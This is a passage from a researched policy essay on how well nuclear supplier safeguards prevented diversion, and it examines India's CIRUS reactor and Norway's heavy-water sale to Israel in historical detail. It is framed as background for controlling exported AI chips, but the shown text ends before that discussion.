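# How well supplier safeguards have prevented diversion of supplied nuclear material, and what the record suggests for exported AI chips

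## What supplier safeguards are and what counts as diversion

Supplier safeguards are the conditions that a country attaches to its exports of nuclear fuel, reactors and related goods to keep them from being used to make weapons. They range in strength from a bare promise by the buyer to regular inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Exporters have attached such conditions since the 1950s, and supporters often claim that buyers almost never diverted supplies that were under inspection. Whether this is true also matters for AI chips, because governments that restrict exports of advanced chips need to know what happens to them after the sale.

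### What exporters supply

The policy behind the trade dates from December 1953, when US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that the United Nations set up an agency to help countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The agency's founding statute gave it two jobs that can conflict: to spread the technology, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not further any military purpose.

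Suppliers mostly provide fuel, reactors, heavy water and training. Reactor fuel is usually uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction, and most power reactors need fuel with a somewhat higher share. A reactor that uses heavy water, which is water rich in the hydrogen isotope deuterium, can run on natural uranium, so a country that obtains heavy water can do without an enrichment plant. Training involves little that an inspector can count, and the IAEA (2022) notes in its *Safeguards Glossary* that fellowships and scientific visits normally require no safeguards.

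Almost every nuclear weapon depends on either plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with at least 20% uranium-235. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it forms in reactors that burn uranium fuel and stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it. An exporter that supplies a reactor therefore supplies a source of plutonium, even if the fuel it delivers is useless for a bomb. So the IAEA's first safeguards rules, from 1961, covered the material a reactor produced as well as the material that went into it.

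### Levels of control

A peaceful-use pledge is a recipient's promise not to use supplied goods for weapons. It is usually part of a cooperation agreement between two governments, who may or may not go on to agree on inspections. Without inspections, the supplier has to rely on the recipient's promise and on what its own intelligence services learn, though it can still cut off further deliveries.

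Suppliers commonly sent their own inspectors to early assistance projects, according to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (UNIDIR, 2020) by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department. Suppliers and buyers later handed nearly all of this work to the IAEA. The value of a supplier's inspections depended on its rights under the contract and its willingness to use them against a customer that might be an ally.

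Under item-specific safeguards, the IAEA inspects only the facilities or shipments named in an agreement, which can include heavy water and equipment as well as nuclear material. The 1961 rules covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. By 1968 the agency had added larger reactors, reprocessing plants, and the factories that convert uranium and make fuel. States at first promised not to use safeguarded items to further "any military purpose", so a government could argue that an explosion for civil engineering was not military. Since 1975 the agreements have explicitly banned using these items for any kind of nuclear explosive.

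India, Israel and Pakistan still have item-specific agreements. The IAEA concluded that in 2024 the items under safeguards in those three countries "remained in peaceful activities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India and Pakistan have both tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely understood to possess them. Because the IAEA's conclusion covers only the items under safeguards, it can be accurate and still give an outsider almost no information about a country's weapons program.

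The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, extended safeguards to whole countries. Every member without nuclear weapons must accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whether imported or produced at home, and subject it to inspection. The treaty also forbids its members to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for making it, to non-nuclear-weapon states unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. That is why the cases of supply on a promise alone date mostly from the 1950s and 1960s. In practice, inspectors concentrated almost exclusively on what states had declared until the 1990s, according to the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*.

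The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997 after the discovery of a hidden weapons program in Iraq, lets inspectors look for what a state has not declared. A state that adopts it must give inspectors access to more places and report, among other things, its uranium mines, its manufacture of certain nuclear equipment, and fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force, 138 of them alongside comprehensive safeguards.

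Of the 137 states that had both instruments in 2024, the IAEA concluded for only 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. UNIDIR notes that none of the eight states whose compliance problems had reached the IAEA's board had a protocol in force at the time. This is weaker evidence for the protocol than it looks, because some of the cases arose before it existed and a government with something to hide has good reason not to join a voluntary arrangement.

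### What inspectors check, and how fast

Inspection at a declared site resembles an audit. The operator keeps accounts of the nuclear material that came in, went out and remains, and the state reports the totals to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the accounts with the reports, count items and measure the material, using instruments that leave it intact or sending samples to a laboratory. They also collect dust samples, which can reveal undeclared nuclear work.

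Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspections. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, and a camera records movements in a storage area or around a reactor. Without them, an operator could replace fuel with dummies or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection, both of which the IAEA lists among known methods of concealment. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

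The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" as its threshold for how much missing material should raise an alarm. One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in the process. The agency also sets a detection goal for each material, which is the time within which inspectors should notice that one significant quantity is missing. The figures in the table come from the US Department of Energy.

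| Material | One significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month; 3 months if still in irradiated fuel |
| HEU | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month; 3 months if still in irradiated fuel |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 12 months |

The one-month goal is still in use: the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of it in a letter of 30 July 2025.

These numbers limit what a clean inspection record can show. An inspector who finds nothing wrong at a plant concludes that nobody diverted a significant quantity or more during the accounting period, so smaller losses can escape notice. Timing is a harder problem. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need about one to three weeks to turn unirradiated plutonium or HEU into weapon components, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still raise the alarm too late. They also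 cannot physically stop a government from taking material. They can report it, and the system relies on the prospect of an early report to deter the attempt.

### Two readings of "diversion"

Inspectors have looked for diversion for over sixty years without an agreed definition of it. John Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, traced the word through the agency's documents. The word does not appear in the IAEA's statute. The 1961 rules defined it broadly, as the use of supplied materials, facilities or equipment for any military purpose or in breach of any other condition of the agreement. The 1965 rules dropped the word, but it returned in the NPT, whose safeguards are meant to prevent "diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses to nuclear weapons".

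The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary described diversion under comprehensive safeguards much more narrowly, as "the undeclared removal of declared nuclear material from a safeguarded facility". On this reading, material that was never declared cannot be diverted.

Carlson thinks this is a mistake, and that readers took an example in the glossary for a definition. He takes diversion to be any forbidden use of nuclear material that is under a peaceful-use commitment, with no need to show that the material physically left a building. His best argument is that NPT members promise to place all their nuclear material under safeguards, so if the ban on diversion applied only to declared material, a state could escape it by declaring nothing. He also cites the IAEA's conduct toward Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993, when the agency acted on a broader understanding of the word.

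Carlson seems right on the legal point, and the IAEA moved closer to his position a few months later. The October 2022 edition of its glossary defines diversion as the use of nuclear material that should be under safeguards for purposes that the relevant safeguards agreement forbids. But the IAEA notes that the glossary has no legal status, and the new definition still depends on a safeguards agreement with the agency. The definition does not apply when a buyer made a promise to its supplier but no such agreement followed. Carlson's wording can cover that case because it requires only a peaceful-use commitment.

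Heavy water is not nuclear material, so it falls outside both Carlson's definition and the IAEA's current one. The agency uses a separate term, "misuse", for forbidden uses of heavy water, equipment or facilities under item-specific safeguards, and for the undeclared production of plutonium in an inspected reactor. The broader 1961 definition makes more sense for judging what suppliers achieved. Exporters sold heavy water on condition that it be used peacefully, and a buyer who made bomb plutonium with it broke that condition, just as a buyer who misused fuel did.

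Forbidden uses also vary with the agreement. A state under comprehensive safeguards may withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine if it makes an arrangement with the IAEA. Under an item-specific agreement, the same use would be diversion because the state has agreed not to use the covered items for any military purpose.

One advantage of the narrow reading is that inspectors can test it plant by plant. The wide reading covers very different acts. In Carlson's sense, a government under comprehensive safeguards has diverted material if it wants a bomb and enriches its own uranium in a secret plant, even if it has misused nothing that an exporter supplied. A count of diversions in the wide sense therefore doesn't measure how well supplier safeguards have performed.

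### Four routes to bomb material

It helps to sort the cases by what the government actually did. The table shows how the definitions treat each route.

| Route | Narrow reading (2001 glossary) | IAEA, 2022 | Carlson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking inspected material | Diversion | Diversion | Diversion |
| Breaking a pledge that nobody checks | Not diversion | Not diversion | Diversion |
| Building or buying outside safeguards | Not diversion | Diversion only under comprehensive safeguards | Diversion only if a peaceful-use commitment covers the material |
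| Keeping material after inspectors lose access | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |

The claim that inspected supplies were almost never diverted applies only to the top row. It may well be true there, and that would be a real achievement, because accounts, seals and cameras are meant to expose the taking of inspected material. But the claim excludes cases in which a supplier asked for a promise and did not check it. India and Israel are largely cases of this kind, and they are at least as instructive for anyone deciding how to sell a dangerous technology.

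The suppliers' record does not count a weapons program as diversion if the country builds or buys what it needs outside safeguards. A country can submit its imported power reactor to every inspection, leave the inspected fuel untouched, and still make a bomb using a separate plant assembled from parts bought abroad. A low count of diversions could therefore mean that inspection discouraged governments from seeking weapons, or only that it led them to do the work at uninspected sites.

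When inspectors lose access to nuclear material, it is hard to tell whether it has been diverted. Carlson explains that the drafters of the model agreement for comprehensive safeguards doubted that the IAEA could often prove diversion, so they included diversion "for purposes unknown" and allowed the board to report a state to the UN Security Council when the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". He adds that the board needs grounds to think diversion more likely than not, unless the state is refusing to cooperate, which is itself a serious breach. Iran is the current example. In June 2026 the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, noted "with grave concern" that the IAEA could draw no conclusion about previously declared material at key Iranian sites, including the country's stock of highly enriched uranium.

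## India: plutonium from a Canadian reactor and American heavy water

India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. It had promised both countries to use their supplies only for peaceful purposes, but neither had secured regular inspections. Other imported reactors in India were under inspection at the time, so its history allows a rough comparison of pledges with and without inspections.

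### What India received

Canada signed the reactor agreement on 28 April 1956 as part of its contribution to the Colombo Plan, an aid program for Asian countries. India would provide the site and local labor, while Canada would pay the costs outside India and train the staff, according to the summary in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). The agreement limited the reactor to peaceful purposes and left the two governments to settle the fuel supply before start-up.

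The reactor's design was well suited to making plutonium. Canada based it on NRX, its own 40-megawatt reactor, which ran on natural uranium and heavy water. DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, a text by opponents of nuclear power, describes NRX as a plutonium producer for the American weapons program. It puts the cost of the Indian reactor at about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million. Canadian officials knew that such a reactor could produce plutonium for weapons. When they estimated India's plutonium stock in 1974, they defined top-grade weapons material by the old purchase specification for plutonium from NRX and a sister reactor, according to a U.S. State Department cable (1974).

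The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water for the reactor, on condition that India use it for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The American briefing by Sisco (1972), in *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*, dates the contract to 16 March 1956 in one annex and 16 March 1960 in another. The reactor started up in July 1960 and took the name CIRUS, from Canada, India and the United States.

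### The control terms

The two governments settled the fuel question in a letter of 6 February 1960 from the Canadian High Commissioner in New Delhi to Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru. Its terms are on record because Harry Williamson, a Canadian diplomat in Washington, showed it to an American official, who was not allowed to keep a copy and wrote down the essentials in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960):

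- Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and the reactor could also use Indian ones.
- India would use the Canadian material, and any plutonium made from it, only for peaceful purposes.
- India's own Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year.
- If Canada asked, the two countries would carry out a joint audit and write the report together.
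- The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel.

The letter acknowledged that nobody could carry out the last of these, because Canadian and Indian fuel would sit in the same reactor and there would be no way to tell which plutonium came from which. An inspector who tracked each fuel element could perhaps have accounted for the two countries' plutonium separately until a reprocessing plant dissolved the elements together, but Canada had no such inspector. Under the letter, India could instead choose to put an amount of plutonium equal to the Canadian share at Canada's disposal for a fair price. Canada also had first option on any plutonium that India did not want to keep.

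The American told Williamson he thought this meant "the Canadians had no safeguards". He also asked how Canada could argue for strong safeguards at the IAEA while giving them up in its own agreement. Williamson, speaking off the record, said he disagreed completely with the terms. He said that Lorne Gray, president of the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had negotiated the original agreement with Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic program, and that Canada's foreign ministry had learned of it only afterwards. Both governments now wanted to keep the terms as quiet as possible.

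Three days later Williamson offered a better defense. He said the 1956 agreement contained no safeguards, so Canada had been unable to add them in 1960. If Canada had refused to agree, he argued, India would have finished the reactor alone and loaded it entirely with Indian fuel. The Canadians feared that the reactor would then fail and damage their prestige. The American replied that his own government tried to close such gaps in its agreements when the customer came back for fuel.

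That tactic works only if the customer needs the fuel. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, which India mined itself, so Canada had given up most of its leverage when it committed to the reactor. The American also worried that if other countries relaxed their terms for natural-uranium reactors, US manufacturers would press for equally soft terms on the enriched-uranium reactors they sold.

Canada took a harder line on power reactors. According to NonPro Archive's *Page 132 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), it told the French government that if Canadian firms bid for nuclear power stations in India, it would insist on adequate safeguards, as Britain and the United States also intended to do.

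### From the reactor to the test

The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more it builds up plutonium isotopes that bomb designers do not want, so the pace of refueling is a clue to a reactor's purpose. In May 1964, US State Department analysts noted that India was changing the CIRUS core every six months. According to the Wilson Center, they considered this interval very short for normal research but ideal for producing weapons-grade plutonium. They concluded that India had deliberately taken a first step toward a bomb by securing uninspected weapons-grade plutonium, or at least the ability to make it. The Hindu reported that the same analysts had no evidence of work on a weapon itself.

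Canadian inspectors who visited the site in June 1968 came away alarmed. They told American diplomats that India had irradiated some fuel so lightly that it would yield weapons-grade plutonium, and that India could make up to 12 kg of plutonium a year, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). Twelve kilograms is one and a half times the IAEA's significant quantity. Canadian officials could see warning signs, but they had no routine right to check where the plutonium went after it left the reactor.

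Around September 1970 India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, then warned India directly not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. But in March 1972 Gray told American diplomats there was "no chance" of a test while Indira Gandhi was prime minister and Homi Sethna ran the atomic program.

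In *Possibility of an Indian Nuclear Test*, Cline (1972), the head of State Department intelligence, estimated that CIRUS had made as much as 70 kg of plutonium and that India might already have separated 50–60 kg of it at a nearby plant. An American intelligence estimate in August 1972 put the stock at enough for 10 to 12 bombs, growing by about two bombs' worth each year. It described India's written promise as the only safeguard on the reactor.

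A proper audit might still have missed a first bomb. In 1972 Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board thought India could easily hide enough material for one device as scrap or processing losses, according to a cable by Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*. One significant quantity was a little over a tenth of the stock that Cline described. Audits would have been more likely to expose a larger arsenal, and the prospect of them might have made the first step toward one look riskier.

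India carried out its test at 8 a.m. on 18 May 1974, more than 100 meters underground. Two hours later, Foreign Secretary Kewal Singh called in the American chargé d'affaires and told him about a "peaceful nuclear explosion", the chargé reported (Schneider, 1974, *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*). American officials immediately assumed that the plutonium came from CIRUS. They had concluded in 1972 that plutonium for a test would probably come from there, because India's other large reactors were under inspection and they knew of no country that had given India plutonium. CIRUS kept running until 2010, and according to Dawn it also produced much of the plutonium in India's later weapons stockpile.

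### Did a "peaceful nuclear explosion" break the promise?

India argued that it had kept its word. Singh told the chargé that the test kept India abreast of technology for mining and earth moving, and that India remained absolutely opposed to military uses. Indian officials had earlier mentioned canals and reservoirs as possible uses. India had defended peaceful explosions before the 1974 test. When it rejected the NPT in 1968, one of its objections was that the treaty's limits on such explosions were one-sided, according to IDSA's *NPT@50*.

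The United States had rejected this reading in advance. On 16 November 1970 it gave India's Atomic Energy Commission a note stating that the technology of peaceful explosives is indistinguishable from that of weapons, so developing them is "tantamount to the development of nuclear weapons". The note quoted the heavy-water contract and specifically ruled out using plutonium from CIRUS for peaceful explosives. The U.S. State Department's *GOI's PNE's Intentions* (1970) observed that, without such a note, India could later have used American silence to defend its own reading of the agreements. India replied that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

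India's position was defensible on the wording of the agreements alone. Cline acknowledged that neither the Canadian nor the American agreement specifically excluded peaceful explosions, and that India had never accepted the two countries' view that the agreements ruled them out. A note that one party sends years after a contract does not change what the other party agreed to. The heavy-water clause also restricted only India's use of the water and did not mention plutonium. The United States inferred its claim to control the plutonium from that clause, which was a natural inference because the reactor could not run without heavy water.

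The superpowers' conduct made the American position harder to defend. The US government had considered offering to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions for India. Less than two months after the Indian test, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground weapons tests and left peaceful explosions to a separate agreement. Some foreign commentators took this as an admission that peaceful explosions differed from weapons tests, and the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* advised American diplomats on how to answer them.

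India's case is much weaker on the facts. The 1972 intelligence estimate found no technical distinction between a simple device for civil engineering and one for war. It also judged that civil explosions made little economic sense for India and predicted that a test would lead to at least a few usable weapons. Cirincione (2006), in *Oh Canada!*, writes that India "cheated" and has since admitted that it was testing a weapon design. If so, India broke its promise even under its own interpretation. This was diversion under the IAEA's 1961 definition, but not under the narrow 2001 definition, because CIRUS was never a safeguarded facility.

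### Whose supplies were they?

The suppliers also quarreled about who was to blame. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the press that the material came "not from an American reactor under American safeguards, but from a Canadian reactor", as NB Media Co-op's *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week* (2024) recalls. He did not mention the heavy water. On 18 June 1974 he privately conceded to Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, that American safeguards had also been "lousy" and had failed to keep India from using the heavy water, according to the summary of the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion'* (1974).

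Officially, it remained unresolved whether American heavy water was still in CIRUS when the plutonium for the device formed, since heavy water stays in a reactor while the fuel is replaced. An August memo in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) urged the government to ask India. The memo argued that the United States had warned India against exactly this course, and that silence would undermine the principle it now wanted other countries to accept. But it also advised waiting until India had given new assurances about Tarapur, the American-built power station near Bombay, so that a dispute over CIRUS would not interfere with getting them.

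One investigator of the American export program later accused his government of a cover-up. In an account reposted as *Cirus reactor's role in a U.S.-India nuclear agreement*, he recalls an official telling him after the test, "This is a Canadian problem, not ours", and says it took him two years to discover the American contribution. But the August memo described the American supply as widely known, since the Canadians kept bringing it up in public. American officials did, however, avoid a formal finding that India had broken its contract with the United States.

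### The inspected reactors

The General Electric reactors at Tarapur came with much stricter terms than CIRUS. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States promised enriched uranium for 25 years and obtained the right to inspect the fuel and equipment. The IAEA took over the inspections in 1971. Nobody has shown that plutonium from Tarapur reached the weapons program.

The inspectors may not deserve all the credit for Tarapur, which was also a poor place to make bomb material. Its operators had to shut a reactor down to change the fuel, so removing fuel early would have meant frequent shutdowns and less electricity for India. Fuel left in for the normal period yields plutonium that is less suitable for weapons. The IAEA still treats this plutonium as a proliferation risk, but India had better material from CIRUS.

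India also depended on the United States for enriched uranium. In 1972 American lawyers saw withholding it as the only step under the nuclear agreements that would really hurt India, which stood to lose up to 400 megawatts of electricity unless France or the Soviet Union supplied it instead. But India could respond by refusing to pay the $15 million it owed for fuel and the $73 million it owed on the loan for the plant.

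The Canadian-designed power reactors in Rajasthan are a fairer test of inspection. They were excellent for producing weapons-grade plutonium because operators could replace fuel while the reactors were running, and they were under a safeguards agreement between Canada, India and the IAEA. The table is based on Cline's assessment of February 1972.

| Site | Origin | Control | Suited to weapons plutonium |
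|---|---|---|---|
| CIRUS | Canada, with US heavy water | Promise only | Yes |
| Tarapur, two reactors | United States | Inspection | No |
| Rajasthan, two reactors, the first about to start | Canada, with US heavy water in the first | Inspection | Yes |
| Kalpakkam, two reactors due in 1977–78 | India | None | Yes |

Cline thought India was unlikely to use plutonium from Rajasthan because the country had other, uninspected sources, not because inspectors would catch a diversion. CIRUS could supply a modest test program until the reactors at Kalpakkam came into operation, and India was building those on the Canadian pattern without foreign help or safeguards. India's record therefore shows that a government with a choice took the uninspected material, but not what it would have done if every reactor had been under inspection.

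Gray had said publicly that the material for the test could not have come from Rajasthan. In June 1974, Canadian officials who had inspected the Canadian-assisted sites privately told the American embassy in Ottawa that this might be true of the device itself, but that they believed Rajasthan had added at least some plutonium to India's weapons-grade stock. They knew of "several" fuel bundles that had left the reactor after producing far less energy than usual. The embassy added that refueling during operation could make it hard for inspectors to confirm how long fuel had been in the reactor.

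The lightly used fuel is the best evidence against the claim that India left its inspected reactors alone, but it is weak evidence because it shows only that India could have extracted plutonium well suited to weapons. The amounts were probably also small. At the production rate implied by the figures for CIRUS, a bundle with less than 20 kg of uranium would have held roughly 10 grams of plutonium, so several bundles would have held far less than the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity. The inspectors may have suspected more than they could document. The embassy found that Canada had not carried out a full review after the test and did not seem to be planning one.

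### How the suppliers tightened their rules

Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment after the test. The Soviet Union had privately tried to discourage the test but did not criticize it afterwards. In 1976 it agreed to provide 200 tonnes of heavy water for the second Rajasthan reactor but required IAEA safeguards, according to a cable in the Ford Library. India therefore lost time and a partner because of the Canadian cut-off, but it could still get foreign supplies.

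The test had a larger effect on other customers. Italy, Japan and South Korea had held back from ratifying the NPT, but all three ratified it within about two years. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020) attributes this partly to threats by the United States and Canada to withhold nuclear technology and materials from countries that stayed outside the treaty. The two suppliers could make that threat because these countries still wanted supplies, whereas India already had its reactor and its own uranium.

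Suppliers also had to stop undercutting one another. In 1975 seven of them, including France, which had not yet joined the NPT, began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. At an early session the Canadians said they would prefer safeguards on a customer's full fuel cycle, according to *U.S. Embassy London telegram 09224*. But the group's 1978 guidelines required inspection only of the supplied items and what came from them. The guidelines did cover heavy water, require buyers to promise not to make any nuclear explosive, and call for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group did not make safeguards on a customer's full fuel cycle a general condition of supply until 1992.

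The United States acted sooner, on its own, through its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act required comprehensive safeguards for exports of reactors and fuel to countries without recognized nuclear-weapon status, including existing customers after a grace period. The United States had promised to fuel India's Tarapur reactors for 25 years, but India refused to open all its facilities to inspectors. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, one of the outcomes American lawyers had foreseen ten years earlier.

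The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its comprehensive-safeguards rule in 2008, after India had agreed to put more of its civilian reactors under inspection. Cirincione had objected in 2006 that foreign fuel for the inspected reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons, even if India diverted none of the supplied material. Canada has since returned to the market, and its uranium producer Cameco has agreed to supply India under a long-term contract worth C$2.6 billion, according to The Tribune's *India, Canada ink 2.6 bn uranium supply pact*.

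## Israel: Norwegian heavy water and an inspection right used once

By nearly all accounts, Israel made the plutonium for its nuclear weapons at Dimona, in a French-built reactor that used Norwegian heavy water. Israel had promised Norway that it would use the water peacefully, much as India had promised its suppliers for the CIRUS reactor. Norway obtained the right to inspect but used it only once, before the reactor had started.

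### What Israel obtained, and from whom

France was Israel's largest nuclear supplier. In October 1957 it secretly agreed to provide a large reactor suited to making plutonium, according to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), a collection of declassified documents. French companies also helped build a plant at Dimona to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. When American diplomats asked about the reactor, France told them it was for "exclusively peaceful use", that French inspectors would visit it and that the plutonium would return to France.

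These assurances are hard to take seriously. Gary Milhollin's *Heavy Water Cheaters* (Foreign Policy, 1987) quotes Francis Perrin, a former head of the French atomic energy agency, as saying in 1986 that France had thought it could give Israel its weapon secrets "provided they kept it to themselves". Much of the public case against Israel comes from Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American campaign group.

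The reactor still needed uranium and heavy water. Uranium was fairly easy to find, and in 1968 Israel diverted a 200-tonne shipment from Belgium on the high seas, in barrels marked as a lead product. Heavy water was harder to find. Milhollin estimates that Dimona needed about 18 tonnes to start, and only the United States and Norway had any for export.

Israel approached the United States and Norway about heavy water in 1956, apparently hoping that the United States would offer the easy terms India had received. American officials answered that a reactor able to produce plutonium would require stricter controls, and Israel dropped its American request. It kept pursuing a deal with Norway, although Norwegian heavy water had cost $95 a pound in 1955 and American heavy water only $28, according to the historian Forland in *Norway's Nuclear Odyssey* (1997).

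Hans Engen, state secretary at Norway's foreign ministry, asked why Israel would pay twice as much for Norwegian heavy water. He concluded that Israel wanted to avoid American inspections, because a civilian project would have bought from the Americans. Freytag's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway* describes the declassified paper that records this, which Ynet dates to January 1959. The two countries completed the sale agreement the following month.

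| Supplier | Supplies | Israel's promise | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Dimona reactor and reprocessing plant, agreed in 1957 | Peaceful use and return of the plutonium, according to France | None known to have been effective |
| Norway | 20 tonnes of heavy water in 1959, 1 tonne in 1970 | Peaceful use, no resale without consent, inspection | One visit |
| United States | 3.9 tonnes of heavy water in 1963 | Peaceful use, inspection | IAEA, but hardly any before the late 1970s |
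| United States | Small research reactor at Soreq, started in 1960 | Peaceful use | IAEA from the mid-1960s |

### The Norwegian terms

Gunnar Randers, the head of Norway's atomic energy institute, saw the sale as a way into the world market. He knew the water was for a 40-megawatt "production reactor", as he called it in a letter of August 1957. Forland thinks Randers would probably have sold the water without conditions as long as the Americans did not object, but the foreign ministry insisted on controls.

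Israel did not like the ministry's draft and invited Randers for a visit. In the talks that followed, Israel agreed to use the water only for peaceful purposes and to let Norway verify this. But it refused checks inside the plant, and Norway accepted a right to confirm only that the water existed outside the reactor. Forland calls this "a serious loophole", though she adds that the IAEA's statute did not clearly require any control of heavy water at the time.

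Milhollin describes a much stronger right than Forland does, writing that, according to the Norwegian foreign ministry, Israel had promised to allow inspection of any facility that used the water. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that a ministry spokesman claimed a right to inspect the Dimona reactor itself in October 1987. If Forland is right, a diligent inspector could have learned that the water had left its drums, but not what happened to the plutonium. Putting the water into a reactor did not in itself break the promise.

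Norway could end the sale if Israel broke the control terms, and could later transfer the inspections to the IAEA, but only with Israel's consent, according to the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Memorandum of Conversation with Norwegian Foreign Ministry* (1959).

Noratom, a Norwegian nuclear export company, bought back heavy water that Britain had not used and shipped it to Israel from there. According to the same memorandum, the water did not pass through Norway because Norsk Hydro, which produced it, had an interest in a fertilizer plant in Egypt and feared for its Arab business. British officials knew the destination and asked for no safeguards of their own.

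### One visit

Norway told an American official about the agreement in June 1959, but his report stalled in the middle ranks of the bureaucracy. Senior officials saw it only in December 1960, after they had discovered Dimona by other means. The State Department then asked Norway to "exercise fully its safeguard rights".

The only check came in 1961, according to Freytag, although Forland dates it to 1962. Jens Christian Hauge, a former Norwegian defense minister, took two samples of heavy water while on a private visit to Israel and found nothing suspicious. Dimona did not start until 1963, and unused heavy water doesn't show how it will be used, so there was little to find. Hauge may also have been a poor choice of inspector. Milhollin counts a former defense minister among the supporters of Israel who set up Noratom, the seller. If he meant Hauge, Hauge was inspecting a sale by a company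 he had helped set up.

There were soon reasons for another inspection. American specialists visited Dimona every year from 1965 to 1969, but it is not clear what they found. The CIA told President Lyndon Johnson in 1968 that Israel had already made a bomb, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water*. Norway may not have known this, but it could have demanded an inspection before it sold Israel another tonne of heavy water on the same terms in 1970.

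### Why Norway held back

The Norwegian and Israeli governments both wanted the sale kept secret, and each later blamed the other for the secrecy. An inspection could have exposed the sale, hurt Norsk Hydro's business in Egypt and damaged Norway's reputation as an honest broker in the Middle East. Milhollin argues that Norway would have had to inspect if the sale had been public from the start. He may be right about 1959, but according to Cohen and Burr, a Stockholm research institute disclosed the sale in the late 1970s, and Norway still did not ask for an inspection until 1987.

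Norway was also badly equipped to inspect. In the late 1950s only the United States had developed methods for checking nuclear work in a customer's country, and small suppliers hoped that the IAEA would take over inspections. Randers chaired the group that drafted the agency's first safeguards rules, a year after accepting much weaker terms from Israel. Even in the late 1980s it was uncertain whether Norway had the technology to investigate how Israel had used the water, according to JTA's *Norway Mulls Probe of How Its Heavy Water Was Used by Israel*.

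The United States had far more influence over Israel than Norway did, but did not use it to force an inspection of the Norwegian heavy water. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted IAEA inspectors at Dimona. Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, refused to accept them "until all reactors are treated as equals", and Eisenhower left office within weeks. President Richard Nixon later accepted Israel's nuclear status as long as it stayed secret. To demand an inspection, Norway would have had to confront a friendly government over a program that Norway's most powerful ally had decided to tolerate.

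By then Norway had little left to withhold, because a reactor keeps most of its heavy water for decades. Cohen and Burr think early American pressure on France and Norway might have stopped the Dimona project at the start. That pressure would have had to come before Norway delivered the water in 1959.

### The requests of 1987 and the buy-back

In the autumn of 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* a detailed account of Israel's weapons work. In November the Wisconsin Project published a study of Norway's sale of heavy water to Israel and its right to inspect it. Norway's foreign ministry rejected the study and said that, as far as it knew, Israel was using the heavy water peacefully.

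The Wisconsin Project says it revealed the inspection right. But Milhollin himself wrote in a 1987 article that Norway released the details of the agreement in October 1986, a month before the study. His campaign did keep the issue in the Norwegian press, and he concedes that questions in parliament also pushed the government to act.

In February 1987 Norway asked Israel to let the IAEA inspect the heavy water. Israel refused in April, saying that the agency was biased against it and that nobody could tell Norwegian heavy water from other supplies. Milhollin replied that the agency already inspected American heavy water in Israel without complaint. Mixing was a real difficulty, as it had been with the fuel at CIRUS, but he proposed that inspectors claim a share of the plutonium equal to Norway's share of the water. Norway made a formal demand in September, and Israel refused again. A Norwegian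 technical team traveled to Israel in October, but Israel did not allow an inspection.

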